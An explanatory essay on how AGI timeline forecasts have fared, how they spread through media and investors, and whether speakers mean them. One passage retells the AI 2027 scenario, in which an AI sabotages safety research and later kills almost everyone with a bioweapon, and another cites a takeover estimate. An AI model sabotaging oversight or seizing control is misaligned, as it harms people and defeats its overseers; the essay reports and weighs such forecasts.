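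The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, or the year to which someone gave 50 percent odds. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about AI slightly below or above human level.

Experts' predicted dates for AI often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 expert predictions, 34 percent put AI 16 to 25 years after the date of writing, as did 39 percent of the 33 non-expert predictions. Armstrong and Sotala saw this as weak evidence for the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Such a date is near enough to make the predictor's work sound important, but too far off for anyone to check soon. They also found that the 15 predictions that had already failed resembled the rest. They concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same faults as the failed ones.

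They did reject another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. In the 55 cases where they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet column. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the public data had no column for who was an expert, but did have one for how each prediction was justified, with "expert authority" as a possible entry. Exactly 62 predictions had that entry, the same as the supposed number of experts. An AI researcher who gave a detailed argument could therefore count as a non-expert, and five people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in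 Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding between the authors about what the data meant.

Armstrong then sorted the predictors again by the work they actually did. The groups were small but clearly differed in the share who put AI 10 to 25 years away, which was 54 percent among researchers working specifically on AGI, 47 percent among futurists, 27 percent among other AI researchers and 13 percent among everyone else.

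AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a different flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. By 2012, a prediction made in 1990 could have failed only if it put AI less than 22 years away, so a prediction of forty years could not yet have failed. Failed predictions are therefore bound to put AI fewer years away than the full set of predictions from their own time. If they looked like the whole database, the newer predictions in it must have put AI fewer years away than the older ones did, so the resemblance can't show that forecasters were repeating themselves.

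A more direct comparison gives some support to the original conclusion. AI Impacts cut the 95 timelines to 65 by removing duplicates and doubtful entries, and found that people writing before and after 2000 expected AI to take about the same number of years. If forecasters say "about thirty years" in every decade, they may not be learning much from the developments in between. The exceptions were the six predictions made before 1980, which were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years.

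The predicted dates in the cleaned data also vary with who made them. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares these public statements with surveys of similar people, which gave dates roughly a decade later. People with a striking date in mind are presumably more likely to announce it. The sample is also narrow, because about 70 percent of the 65 predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, one close circle of futurists, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

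The pattern has changed since then. As of late 2026, most of the founders' predicted dates are one to three years away, so the old suspicion that people choose dates too distant to check no longer applies. Readers will soon be able to check whether these predictions were right, and they can already check some of them.

### Scoring recent forecasts

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked for old long-range forecasts to learn from and found that many were too vague to score. The forecasts below are specific enough to try scoring. The forecasters rarely said how to test them, so the table uses the most natural reading of their words.

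| Speaker and date | Claim | Test | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, 2011 | Even odds of AGI by 2028 | Human-level AI exists by then | Not yet due |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | Beats the ablest people across intellectual work by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | Share of all new code by September 2025 | Wrong in general, roughly right for some AI companies |
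| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Amodei's definition of powerful AI | Not yet due |
| Elon Musk, August 2026 | By the end of 2027, AI can do "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level" | No digital task left at which people do better | Not yet due |

**Musk** has the worst record of the three men. At the end of 2025, the best models couldn't reliably complete programming tasks that take a person three hours, and they solved only about 40 percent of the FrontierMath problems. Having more facts available than anyone alive hardly made them "smarter than any one human", since in a sense a search engine already had that. When Musk made the forecast, Marcus offered to bet against it in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and another entrepreneur proposed raising the stake to $10 million, but Musk did not respond.

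Musk's new deadline is the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, calls this the old prediction with the date quietly pushed back. Musk has changed the wording a bit, leaving out physical work and promising superhuman ability at everything else. But the timing supports Marcus, since the deadline moved 24 months in the 28 months between the two statements. Musk has also pushed back a grander forecast. In April 2024 he thought AI would exceed all humans combined in five years, and Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he told *The Economist* it would take about five years.

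Musk loosened the new deadline within weeks of setting it. Mehta (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* that he expected AI to outperform people in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028. In 2022 he had said AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, a forecast that Wadhwa and Marcus also challenged in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000*. If AGI does arrive in 2029, that forecast will have been right, and more accurate than the later ones, including the one he made two years afterward.

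Whether Amodei's forecast about code came true depends on whose code he meant. He made it in an answer about jobs, so most listeners would have taken it to cover programming in general. By that standard it failed, because coding agents won over many programmers only in the winter of 2025–26, after the six months had run out. He was much closer about the AI companies themselves. By early 2026, 80,000 Hours was discussing companies where AI wrote 90 to 95 percent of the code. He had a good view of his own company and apparently assumed that everyone else would follow as quickly. That is an easy mistake to make, and investors who repeat it could lose money.

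Dario Amodei's forecasts of powerful AI have been steadier than Musk's. In early 2025 he thought a "country of geniuses in a data centre" quite likely within two to three years, or between early 2027 and early 2028. His January 2026 essay said it could be as little as one to two years away, which gives the same dates. Anthropic's own window is slightly earlier and has only just opened. Keeping to the same date as it approaches carries a real risk of being wrong, which a forecaster can avoid by always saying "the end of next year".

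The test will be hard to apply. The best models can already do difficult mathematics at a level few people can match, but Amodei's definition covers *most* relevant fields, and there is no agreed way to check whether a model meets it.

Legg's forecast can't be scored like Musk's, because he gave even odds rather than saying that the event would happen. A common method for such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Legg's 50 percent will score 0.25 in either case, since (0.5 − 1)² and (0.5 − 0)² are the same. His newer figure of 65 percent will score about 0.12 if minimal AGI arrives before 2028 and about 0.42 if it doesn't.

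Legg's date looks better now than it did in 2011. It was 23 years earlier than the median for ordinary AI researchers in the MIRI data and five years earlier than the median for AGI researchers. The Metaculus median is now April 2030, much nearer to his date than to theirs. This is some evidence in his favour, because he kept his prediction while others moved towards it, but forecasters can all move in the same direction and still be wrong.

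### Scoring the sceptics

Sceptics make forecasts too, although they tend to state them as doubts. Marcus was right that no AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he also seriously doubted the scenario's suggestion that a leading company would have a model "great" at helping with AI research by late 2025. "Great" is vague, but he was probably right again. METR's November 2026 estimate of faster progress at Anthropic compares recent work with a period that ended in October 2025. But anyone who took Marcus's doubt to mean that such help was many years away would have been surprised within twelve months.

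His latest assessment of AI looks too harsh. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, set ten challenges for AI to meet by the end of 2027. Ordinary people could do some of them, and only exceptional people could do the others. In September 2026 he wrote that AI had solved "approximately zero" of them. But one challenge is to turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. AI systems now write computer-checked proofs of research-level results, so at least that challenge looks largely met. AI has not yet been shown to meet others, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer prize.

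In February 2025 Marcus also declared, in the title of a *Fortune* commentary, that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI". Pure scaling means improving models only by using more data and computing power. The claim was true, and developers had already added a new kind of training to make reasoning models. But it could mislead readers into thinking that progress was ending, when by Epoch AI's index progress had sped up in 2024.

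In the second half of 2025, 80,000 Hours noticed that some journalists and academics were saying GPT-5 had shown that progress had more or less stopped, that AI was basically useless, and that its makers might go bankrupt any day. The claim about progress was already wrong, because GPT-5 was on the faster trend. The claim about usefulness is hard to reconcile with how much customers were paying. None of the three leading American developers in the survey described below went bankrupt, and their combined revenue had grown nearly fivefold in a year.

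Claims that AI cannot do a specific task have sometimes quickly proved wrong. In January 2022, Yann LeCun said in a podcast interview that a system trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By the end of that year, ChatGPT could explain this. LeCun's broader argument, that text alone gives a poor understanding of the physical world, might still be right.

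Surveyed experts have predicted some AI advances too early and others too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares their forecasts for particular tasks with what happened. They expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, but neither had happened when the magazine checked. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2026, and it did so in 2021. AI also learned to answer open-ended factual questions four years earlier than they expected.

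In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls acquaintances who staked their careers on AI roughly a decade ago. He thought it was a bad bet at the time and now admits that it succeeded beyond anything he imagined. His examples, who include a co-founder of Anthropic, did unusually well from the bet, but they made it long before most investors did.

### The survey of forecasts for 2025

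A fairer test is to ask many people the same precise questions and check every answer. AI Digest, which explains AI to general readers, did this for 2025. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that 421 people answered the survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most came through the organisation's newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the respondents were not typical of the public, or even of AI researchers.

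Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
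| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on the benchmarks. In a year when every score rose a great deal, they were almost exactly right about two of the five, somewhat too high on one and too low on the other two. But people who answered late had less left to predict, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent.

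Respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 also expected higher benchmark scores than the others. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. Predicting next year's benchmark scores correctly is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about AGI. Two people can agree on every test score for 2025 and still disagree by decades about AGI if one of them thinks the tests leave out most of what makes a worker useful.

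The revenue forecasts were far too low. At the end of 2025, annualised revenue (a company's current monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) was nearly double the median forecast. This was partly because the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew about 4.8-fold. Tripling even the $6.4 billion figure gives only $19.2 billion.

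The respondents were among the most bullish people anywhere about AI, yet customers spent far more than they expected, which is awkward for both sides of the argument about hype. Revenue has kept climbing since. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* cites an estimate of about $175 billion a year for the whole generative AI industry in June 2026. That total covers many more companies than the survey did, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, though OpenAI and Anthropic seem to account for most of the market for the leading models. High revenue doesn't mean that AI companies are profitable or have achieved AGI. Still, an investor who dismissed every AGI date as sales talk and assumed that sales would disappoint too would have made a serious mistake in 2025.

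The same people overestimated how much the public would worry. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the share who did.

### What a poor record implies

A long list of failed dates can't show that AGI is distant, because until AGI arrives, every forecast of it whose deadline has passed will have been wrong, whether AGI is one year away or a hundred. By the end of 1996, for example, people had been predicting a computer chess champion for almost forty years, and everyone whose deadline had passed had been wrong. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997.

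For the same reason, sceptics get little credit for having been right so far about AGI. Their claims about what AI could do before AGI are more informative, because those could have turned out true or false, and their record on them is mixed.

We can use a founder's bad record to judge how much weight to give a new prediction. Suppose that, from other evidence, you put the chance of AGI within two years at 20 percent, and then a founder announces that it will come within two years. If this founder would say so 90 percent of the time when it was true and 30 percent of the time when it was false, the announcement is three times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. Your odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, and your probability from 20 percent to about 43 percent. But if the founder says "within two years" every year regardless of the evidence, the announcement is equally likely either way, and your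 probability should stay at 20 percent.

Lowering the estimate below 20 percent would make sense only if the founder were more likely to announce AGI when it was far away than when it was near. Musk's record is almost reason enough to leave the estimate unchanged when he names a new date, but it is no reason to lower it.

There is reason to discount experts' predictions as well as salesmen's. Conversable Economist suggests that the people with the most imagination and knowledge in a field may be so excited by its advances that they understate the difficulties, and Simon knew his field well. But the blog adds that the excessive optimism of 1957 doesn't prove that similar optimism today is unfounded.

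A date passing without AGI is some evidence for a later arrival, even if nobody made a bad prediction about that date. In February 2025, Metaculus forecasts gave about a 25 percent chance that AGI would arrive before October 2026, and another 25 percent that it would arrive after April 2038 or never. If forecasters had learned nothing except that the first date had passed without AGI, the chance of a wait beyond April 2038 would have risen to 33 percent (25 of the remaining 75), and their median should also have moved later. But by early December the median was almost exactly where it had been in February 2025, presumably because progress in 2026 had offset the passage of time.

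When a predicted date passes without AGI, people should become somewhat less confident that AGI is close, unless other evidence outweighs the miss. How much less depends on how likely they had thought AGI was by that date. In April 2024, hardly anyone outside a small circle thought AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, so its failure to appear should barely have changed most people's minds.

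Some forecasts have also been right about what would happen but wrong about when. State of AI Report's *Predictions*, which grades the annual forecasts in Benaich's report, describes the misses as "Timing, more than direction". In 2023, the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, which was graded a miss a year later but then came true. The report keeps such misses on its record, and investors have good reason to do the same. Anyone who backed a company in 1957 to build the world chess champion by 1967 would have been right about the technology but would have had to wait thirty years longer than expected for a return.

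## How do timeline claims spread, and do the speakers mean them?

People usually hear predictions of near-term AGI third- or fourth-hand. A founder writes an essay or gives an interview, podcasters and social media accounts pick out the date, newsletter writers argue about it, and newspapers report the argument. Investors then repeat the date in their own letters and reports. A few people both make the predictions and invest, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published a long essay about imminent AGI in 2024 and then started an investment fund.

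People who repeat a timeline claim usually include the predicted date, but they often leave out the speaker's definition of AGI, the probability, the conditions and when the speaker made the forecast. AI 2027, a scenario that five authors published on 3 April 2025, is a good example because they kept a record of their actual forecasts and later listed what the press had got wrong.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), begins by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. That is a fair summary, but it merges three different claims. Altman had suggested that AGI might arrive within a presidential term, Hassabis had said it was probably three to five years away, and Amodei was talking about powerful AI, which he defines differently.

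### The story and the forecasts behind it

AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a blog post in 2021 that imagined how AI would develop up to 2026. OpenAI hired him a year later. He broke with the company in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, according to *Introducing AI 2027* on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander is a co-author of AI 2027 and rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

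Eli Lifland, another co-author, retold the plot on the AI safety podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By early 2026, AI software progresses 1.5 times as fast as it would with people alone. A leading American company, called OpenBrain in the story, comes close to automating all its programming in early 2027, and China steals its model. The AI then improves itself so quickly that within about a year it is much better than the best people at every cognitive task. Staff notice signs that it is sabotaging safety research, someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other they slow down for a few months and end up with AI that does what its makers want, though they were never confident that it would.

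AI 2027 depicts faster progress than its authors expected when they published it. They regarded 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI, or close to it, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team started writing and 2028 by publication, while Lifland's was 2031. By AGI they meant AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland told AXRP that they kept the earlier date because moving the story back a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting. At the launch, Astral Codex Ten answered "sort of no" to the question of whether the team really expected things to move this fast. It compared the story to an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that events would move more slowly in about four futures out of five.

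A scenario made of likely events tends to have AI advance sooner than its writers' median forecast. *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a round-up of reactions by the AI Futures Project, explains why. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30 percent chance of happening, and any of them would delay AI. The most plausible scenario leaves out all three because each is unlikely. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. Someone writing such a scenario should therefore expect some delay, without being able to say which event will cause it.

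### What the audience heard

Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Kokotajlo also appeared on the *New York Times* podcast Hard Fork and on the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show, and team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Lifland had put the chance of so much attention at only about one in ten. These figures measure curiosity, and some visitors may have read only a few paragraphs and left unconvinced.

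In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo. One headline on the transcript (Douthat, 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*) was "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Kokotajlo and his co-authors had written two endings for *AI 2027*, partly because they feared that a single one would make them look more certain than they were. The headline reduced both endings to one outcome and presented the most likely year as the only forecast.

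The US vice president, JD Vance, later told Douthat that he had read the paper. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* cites this as an example of a different kind of loss. The paper was meant to warn about AI that nobody can control, but Gyges thinks readers broadly took it as a warning about competition with China. If so, it gave some readers a reason to speed up AI development, even though it was meant to encourage slowing down.

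Lifland told AXRP that the title had helped fix attention on the date more than the team expected. He was glad that many people had started taking fast progress seriously, but some readers focused on exactly 2027, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median forecast.

Technical criticism reached far fewer people than the title did, but it changed the forecasts. One of the team's two models extrapolated the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, and gave weight to the possibility that each doubling of that length would take less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take only five years. A reader named Peter Johnson pointed out that this assumption outweighed everything else in the model, which would predict AGI within a few years even if it started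 from "a sloth with an abacus". The team admitted that it had built this part in a quick-and-dirty way, but still thought the trend was a real possibility. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

### The revisions, and how newspapers reported them

The figures in the table come mostly from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026). The figures for April 2026 reflect the shift of about a year and a half that the team announced in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

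| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

By January 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast back by about two and a half years. Several newspapers described a much more dramatic change. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the *Irish Examiner* reported the same thing under almost the same headline. The trade site TechCentral.ie reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues had pushed superintelligence back to 2034.

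The AI Futures Project complained of three mistakes in the coverage. Some reporters implied that the authors had once been confident about 2027. Some compared the old *most likely* year with a different kind of figure, the model's new output when every input was set to its median. Some attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo, because the project's website showed Lifland's settings by default. This last mistake probably explains much of the apparent shift to later dates, since Lifland had always expected AGI later than Kokotajlo did.

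The authors accepted some of the blame because they hadn't prominently displayed their original medians or their new most likely year. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first and wrote to every publication. One author reported in the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that only one publication had replied, and that it denied anything was wrong with its article.

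The 2034 date was still circulating nine months later. On 12 October 2026, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. In fact, he had moved it from 2028 to December 2030. Later in the article, Voss gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence, a higher standard than AGI, so the headline uses the superintelligence date for AGI. Voss mentions that the revision dated from January, but not that Kokotajlo had since moved his dates earlier twice.

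By October the team had been moving its dates earlier for six months. In April, after coding agents had improved faster than expected over the winter, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He used the term for AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the median again, to November 2027. Voss, however, told readers that such systems would arrive in the early 2030s.

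Some of the sceptical evidence in the article was also old. It included a survey from March 2025 and a 2024 remark by the AI researcher François Chollet, which had recirculated that month. Each was accurate when it first appeared, but together in an article dated October 2026, they made it look as if experts had recently become more sceptical. Most of the forecasts that had changed that year had moved towards earlier dates.

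Even an author's own words can be out of date when they reach the public. AXRP released its interview with Lifland in August 2026 but had evidently recorded it months earlier, because he described the January forecasts as the team's latest. Listeners heard that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder was 2029, but he had dropped that estimate four months before the release.

### Back to 2027

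The team had also been comparing events with the scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In August, they and Halstead put it at 70 to 90 percent. On 5 November, METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. If that estimate is right, according to Lifland and colleagues, the speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. This is only one measure, but they consider it especially important because AI that speeds up AI research drives later events in the scenario.

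On 10 November they published their current forecast. They think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance of AGI, as they define it, before 2028. The most bullish of them therefore has a median no later than the end of 2027, which was Kokotajlo's median when he started writing.

This revision spread within days, mainly through newsletters. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its report, wrote the day after the report that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounded (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) gathered the reactions on 18 November in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not, and worried that some people were starting to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the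 baseline rather than a possibility.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected four days later that people were changing their minds too quickly. He argued that METR had studied the automation of AI research and had found no evidence that an AI which excels at research will soon excel at everything else. Many people with long timelines expect progress to slow at exactly that point, because it is hard to collect data on other kinds of work. Tadepalli is a careful critic and quotes the team's 35 to 65 percent correctly, but even he strengthens the claim when he sums it up as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027. The team reserves that word for something further off, which Lifland defines as AI whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median one.

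Since August, the authors have been forecasting what will happen if companies go as fast as is technically possible. They are also campaigning for companies to slow down. If a government imposes a pause in 2027, a missed date won't count against the forecast, but a newspaper that leaves out the condition will probably still report the forecast as a failure.

In October 2026 the investor Benaich also used the date, in a prediction that read only "AGI 2027". There is no evidence that he took it from the scenario. But his readers got a year with no definition, probability or condition, which is roughly what people who knew only the scenario's title got from it.

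### The case that short timelines are sales talk

A newspaper can distort a sincere forecast, but critics of the AI industry say that many forecasts were not sincere. Gary Marcus calls claims of imminent AGI "marketing", according to Voss, and says the people who make them either don't know what the term originally meant or are "deliberately lowering the bar".

In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is largely a marketing term for several kinds of automation, many of which work badly. They argue that people who promise paradise and people who fear extinction are making the same sales pitch, because both tell the public that the technology is enormously powerful and inevitable. The technology critic Paris Marx, who hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, has similarly argued that executives' talk of superhuman machines, whether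 hopeful or fearful, distracts from what their products do now and what the data centres cost.

A warning that AI could end civilisation can also advertise it. Customers may infer that such a powerful technology can easily handle routine work such as invoicing. The person who gives the warning looks responsible, and politicians may ask them to help write the rules. Debate about extinction also draws attention away from errors, working conditions and electricity bills. Customers can't test the warning, whereas they could test a company's promise that its software would halve the time needed to close the books.

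The critics claim that such talk makes AI companies look more valuable than they are, and that the speakers don't believe what they say. The evidence for these two claims is different. Someone who sincerely fears a disaster can still advertise a product by voicing that fear. Bender and Hanna argue mostly for the first claim, and their argument would hold even if every founder were proven honest.

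### What the evidence can tell apart

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Musk has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at around 20 percent and Amodei at 10 to 25 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023, says 10 to 20 percent, while Yann LeCun, who has an AI company to promote, thinks disaster is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These estimates don't follow the speakers' commercial interests. A person can evidently reach Amodei's range without having anything to sell, though that doesn't prove that Amodei reached it honestly. Hinton also calls all such figures wild guesses based on gut feeling, and speakers can bias such guesses toward what suits them without lying.

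Some people outside the companies also predict short timelines. Paul Christiano, who once led language model safety research at OpenAI, has said that AI could take over within six to twelve months, and wants a pause until the technology is more secure. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Neither is raising money to build it, so their forecasts are evidence against the idea that only people selling AI make such predictions. But non-profit researchers and podcasters can also benefit from alarm, which brings donations and listeners.

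These outsiders are also less independent than they look. Christiano and Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI. Gyges argues that people who leave a company seriously disagree with it about something, but may still take most of its assumptions for granted. The forecasters read each other's drafts too, and Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on hers. Most important, many of the forecasts that shortened in November 2026 did so because of METR's report, which drew on data from inside Anthropic. Those changes are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to several independent ones.

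Kokotajlo's record is a small test of whether an employer's interests determine what someone says. His median forecast fell from 2029 to 2027 at about the time he joined OpenAI in 2022. If he had shortened it to please the company, he might have lengthened it after he left in 2024, but it stayed at 2027 until February 2025. He then moved it by a year, mainly because of an argument Lifland had helped develop. This makes deliberate salesmanship unlikely in his case, but it doesn't show whether he saw good evidence at OpenAI in 2022 or just absorbed his colleagues' views.

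Outsiders who worry about AI don't always agree with the companies, either. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, put the chance of Anthropic's official prediction coming true at about 6 percent. He wrote this in late 2025, well before METR's report, so his estimate may have changed. He still gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all. A company that only wanted to impress investors would do better to say "within a decade", which sounds exciting and takes ten years to disprove. But Musk's missed dates seem to have done him little harm, so a near deadline may be less risky for a founder than for a professional forecaster.

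Private statements are better evidence of motive than public ones, because a person who is only selling has no reason to keep it up among friends. The AI Futures Project wrote in April 2026 that some researchers at AI companies expected AI to automate AI research even sooner than the team did, and were "doubling down, both in public and in private discussions". The team had picked out researchers it respected and noted that many others had longer timelines. Its account therefore shows that some insiders mean what they say, but not that most do, and it doesn't cover chief executives. Some older evidence about them comes from emails made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In 2017, when the company had no product to advertise, its founders were arguing in private about who might end up with a dictatorship based on AGI. The emails show that they took AGI seriously, but not that they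 believed any particular date they have given since.

Actions can distinguish believers from bluffers if bluffers would expect to lose much more by taking them. The AI Futures Project invited sceptics to bet, and soon agreed an even bet of $100 that AI would reach its "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. That sum is too small to show much, and Lifland's own median for the milestone was 2030, so he would have expected to lose. Larger bets have a different problem, because people who expect AI to transform or destroy the economy would collect their winnings when money might matter least to them.

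Kokotajlo took a bigger risk when he left OpenAI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. He had also planned his finances around his forecast. In February 2024 he wrote that he expected to need some money within three years, because that was about when the chance of AGI would reach 50 percent. These choices strongly suggest that he believed his forecast, although people have made greater sacrifices for beliefs that turned out to be false.

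Heavy data-centre spending doesn't by itself show that a company's leaders expect AGI soon, because some cautious executives spend just as much. In February 2025, a month after Microsoft announced its $80 billion data-centre budget, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". His example also slightly weakens the critics' case, since he evidently didn't need to promise AGI to get shareholders to accept a huge budget. His scepticism may not have been disinterested, though, because Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had terms that depended on AGI.

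How a forecast changes over time may be more informative than any of these. Someone who follows the evidence should sometimes revise a forecast in an unwelcome direction. AI 2027 pushed its dates back several times in 2025, which newspapers covered as a retreat by doomsayers, and brought them forward in 2026. A pure salesman would have had no reason to push them back. Altman's best-known dates have only moved earlier, which fits both a believer who sees rapid progress and a salesman. Accuracy does little to distinguish the two. Todd found that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and that someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. Their claims were therefore not detached from reality, but a salesman with good inside information could have been just as accurate.

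### Sincere beliefs can still be selected

Even if every founder is honest and none of them change their minds, investors' choices can fill the industry with people who expect AGI soon. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 would-be founders expect AGI within five years. If investors fund 10 percent of those 200 and 2 percent of the other 800, they fund 20 founders who expect AGI within five years and 16 who don't. More than half of the funded founders then hold that view, compared with a fifth of the original group. The example assumes that investors strongly prefer founders who expect AGI soon, but a weaker preference would shift the mix in the same direction.

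An investor who met only the 20 funded believers would get a misleading idea of what informed people think, even after carefully checking their honesty. The believers would say the same things in private as in public, and they might well stake their savings on their predictions.

Even before funding is involved, AI attracts people with short timelines, because those who expect AGI soon are more likely to want to work on it. In 2021, when his median forecast was about 2060, Lifland discounted the dates he heard from people in AI and AI safety for this reason. Spending time around people with short timelines can also shorten a person's own. Lifland's median moved from 2038 to 2035 in the first half of 2024, and he attributed this at least partly to being around people who expected AGI sooner.

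Lifland discounted the views of the people around him because they were a biased sample, and this didn't serve him very well. In July 2022 he admitted that he had badly underestimated progress on two well-known AI tests, and he cut ten years off his median. He was right about the bias, but on those tests, at least, the people around him had been closer to the truth than he was.

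## Why would a forecast of AGI change what investors do?

A founder's forecast of AGI can change what investors will pay for shares even if they think it is probably wrong, because a small chance of an enormous payoff can be worth a lot of money. The forecast can make the payoff look larger or nearer, and can make it seem dangerous to let a rival build AGI first. It can also attract the money and talent that help make it come true.

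### A larger payoff and a nearer one

A company whose AI helps an accountant earns a software fee, but if the AI could replace the accountant, the company could in principle earn something closer to a salary. Maurice (2024), writing for an AI start-up, used an argument of this kind in *“AI’s $600B Question” and AGI’s $34T Answer*, a reply to David Cahn, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital. Cahn had asked how AI companies would earn enough to pay for their data centres, and had compared their products with Netflix and Spotify subscriptions. Maurice argued that such services would look like "child's play" beside AGI, and that the spending was therefore a rational bet.

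An investor values such a bet by multiplying the payoff by its probability, then discounting the result because the money could have earned a return elsewhere during the wait. A payoff of X with probability p, received after t years, is worth pX/(1 + r)^t today, where r is the required annual return.

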